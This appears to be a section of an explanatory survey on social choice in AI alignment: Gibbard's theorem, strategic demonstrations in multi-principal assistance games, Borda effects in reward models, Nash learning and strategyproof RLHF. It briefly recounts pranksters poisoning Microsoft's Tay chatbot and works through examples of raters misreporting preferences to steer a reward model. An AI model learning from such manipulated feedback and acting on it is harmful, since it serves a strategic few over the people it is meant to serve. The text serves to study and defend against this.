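The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that this problem affects every rule that doesn't use chance and can produce at least three outcomes, unless one person dictates the result. If people may have any preferences, somebody will sometimes gain by misreporting theirs. In 1978 he extended the proof to rules that use chance. Broadly, the only rules under which nobody ever gains by lying are lotteries over rules that either leave the choice to one person or allow only two outcomes.

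### Learning from people who want to influence the robot

In an *assistance game*, a robot serves a person and has to infer their goals from their behaviour. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies robots that serve several people. Each person demonstrates a task, and the robot then tries to maximise the sum of their rewards. Because a demonstration works like a vote, Gibbard's theorem on strategic voting applies, and people may have an incentive to misrepresent their goals.

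Some robots learn by matching the average behaviour in the demonstrations. Suppose one person wants the robot to spend 60% of its time in the kitchen and another demonstrates 20%. If the first person honestly demonstrates 60%, the robot spends 40% of its time there. The first person can get the 60% they want by demonstrating 100%, because the average of 100% and 20% is 60%. Fickinger and colleagues show that a computer can find such a demonstration quickly even in larger problems, so the difficulty of the calculation doesn't prevent this kind of manipulation.

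Their remedy is to learn from demonstrations that matter to the people giving them. If someone's work produces its own reward, misleading the robot means doing that work badly. Let β be the importance of that reward relative to the robot's later behaviour. If every outcome is worth a whole number from 0 to M, lying costs at least β and gains at most M, so honesty is best whenever β is above M. (The paper applies the limit M to each step's reward, but in a task with several steps it has to cover the total.)

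Smaller consequences also discourage lying. Suppose three people vote for one of three options, with ties broken at random. One voter values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two people vote for the second and third options. An honest vote produces a three-way tie worth 0.33 on average, while a vote for the second option secures 0.4. If the voter also has to live with the option they voted for, for as long as the robot's choice will last, lying loses them 0.1 and gains them only 0.07. Over all possible utilities that add up to 1, this reduces the share for which lying can benefit the voter from 1/3 to 1/9. An earlier paper with the same title, by Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), shows that letting people control the robot for longer before it takes over also makes lying less attractive.

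The consequences may need to be large. In a small grid world, the strategic person became honest only when β exceeded about 100. Many systems also learn from people who lose nothing by misbehaving. In 2016, pranksters taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to make racist remarks in less than a day. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts.

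Honest demonstrations also reveal too little. Alice would demonstrate option 1 and Bob option 3, so the robot would never learn that option 2 has the highest total. Fickinger and colleagues suggest a robot that carries out each choice only the first time a person makes it, which leads people to reveal their second and third choices. An option earns 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second place, and so on. The robot picks an option at random half the time and otherwise picks in proportion to the points. For Alice and Bob, this gives an average total utility of about 1.0, compared with 1.4 for option 2. The rankings still don't show how strongly anyone prefers one option to another.

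### Conflicting feedback on language models

Developers often train language models on people's comparisons of two answers. A *reward model* learns a score r for each answer, so that the chance that a random rater prefers answer y to answer z is close to 1/(1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z)))). The language model then learns to write answers with high scores. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls the training objective a "hidden ballot box" because it combines conflicting judgements without anyone choosing a voting rule.

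Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, find that with unlimited data and a separate score for every answer, the reward model ranks answers by their *Borda score*, the average share of raters who prefer an answer to a randomly chosen alternative. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Then 60% prefer A to B and 60% prefer A to C, so A's score is 60%. Only 40% prefer B to A, but every rater prefers B to C, so B's score is the average of 40% and 100%, or 70%. The model learns to prefer B, although most raters prefer A.

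This favours compromise, but it also makes the result depend on which answers are in the data. Adding three paraphrases of A that raters like equally changes the scores to 54% for A and 52% for B. Language models produce many near-copies, so this can easily happen. A reward model with a limited set of parameters can even rank two answers in the opposite order from every rater, because fitting other comparisons reduces the total error more.

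*Nash learning from human feedback* looks for a policy whose answers raters would prefer at least half the time to those of any other policy, rather than reducing the comparisons to a single score. In the example, this policy always chooses A. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, it chooses randomly among the three.

Halpern and colleagues report a strong guarantee for this method. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, and raters choose according to the formula above with utility differences multiplied by η, so a larger η means more consistent choices. For large η, standard training with no limit on how far the model may move from its starting point can produce answers whose average value to people is only about 1/η of the best available. Nash learning guarantees at least about 2/η of the best available, and no method that uses one comparison per rater can guarantee more. These theorems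 assume idealised training and honest raters.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a method never rewards any of k raters for lying, its worst-case total utility is at most 1/k of the best possible, or 10% with ten raters. The proof uses Gibbard's theorem, which implies that such a method either lets one rater dictate the result, so the others may get nothing, or allows only two outcomes, which may both be nearly worthless to everyone.

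Accepting some lying can be just as harmful. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under one existing method, a single strategic rater can destroy almost all the achievable utility. In a milder example, one rater cares only about detail and another only about humour. Answer a scores 0.5 on each, and answer b scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on humour. If both raters report honestly, a wins by 1 to 0.75. If the first rater pretends to dislike humour as much as they like detail, a's total falls to 0.5 and b wins.

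Their remedy is to estimate how much each rater values each feature and take the median. If three raters value humour at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, but the third reports 3 instead, the average rises from 0.43 to 1.23 while the median stays at 0.5. Because the estimates are uncertain, they also choose the policy with the best worst-case result across the plausible medians. If the comparisons cover enough kinds of answer, the possible gain from lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per rater.

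The average loss of utility across raters is at most about √(d/k) + k√(d/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. More raters reduce the first term but increase the second. If the number of raters doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same. A median can also give no weight to a minority's strong preferences. If six raters in ten don't care about humour, its median weight is zero however much the other four value it.

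The method avoids the 1/k limit by assuming that the model can adjust every feature independently. The model could then be as detailed and as funny as anyone wanted, and raters would disagree only about how much of each they would like. This assumption fails for the two answers above, where more detail comes with less humour, and for the traffic signal, where speed conflicts with safety. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the conflicts between objectives that make multi-objective learning difficult.

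Developers could avoid combining preferences by training a model for each person, as *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) advocates. Someone who misreported their preferences would then mainly get worse answers themselves. Separate models suit private conversations, but people at the same crossing or watching the same television still have to share one outcome.
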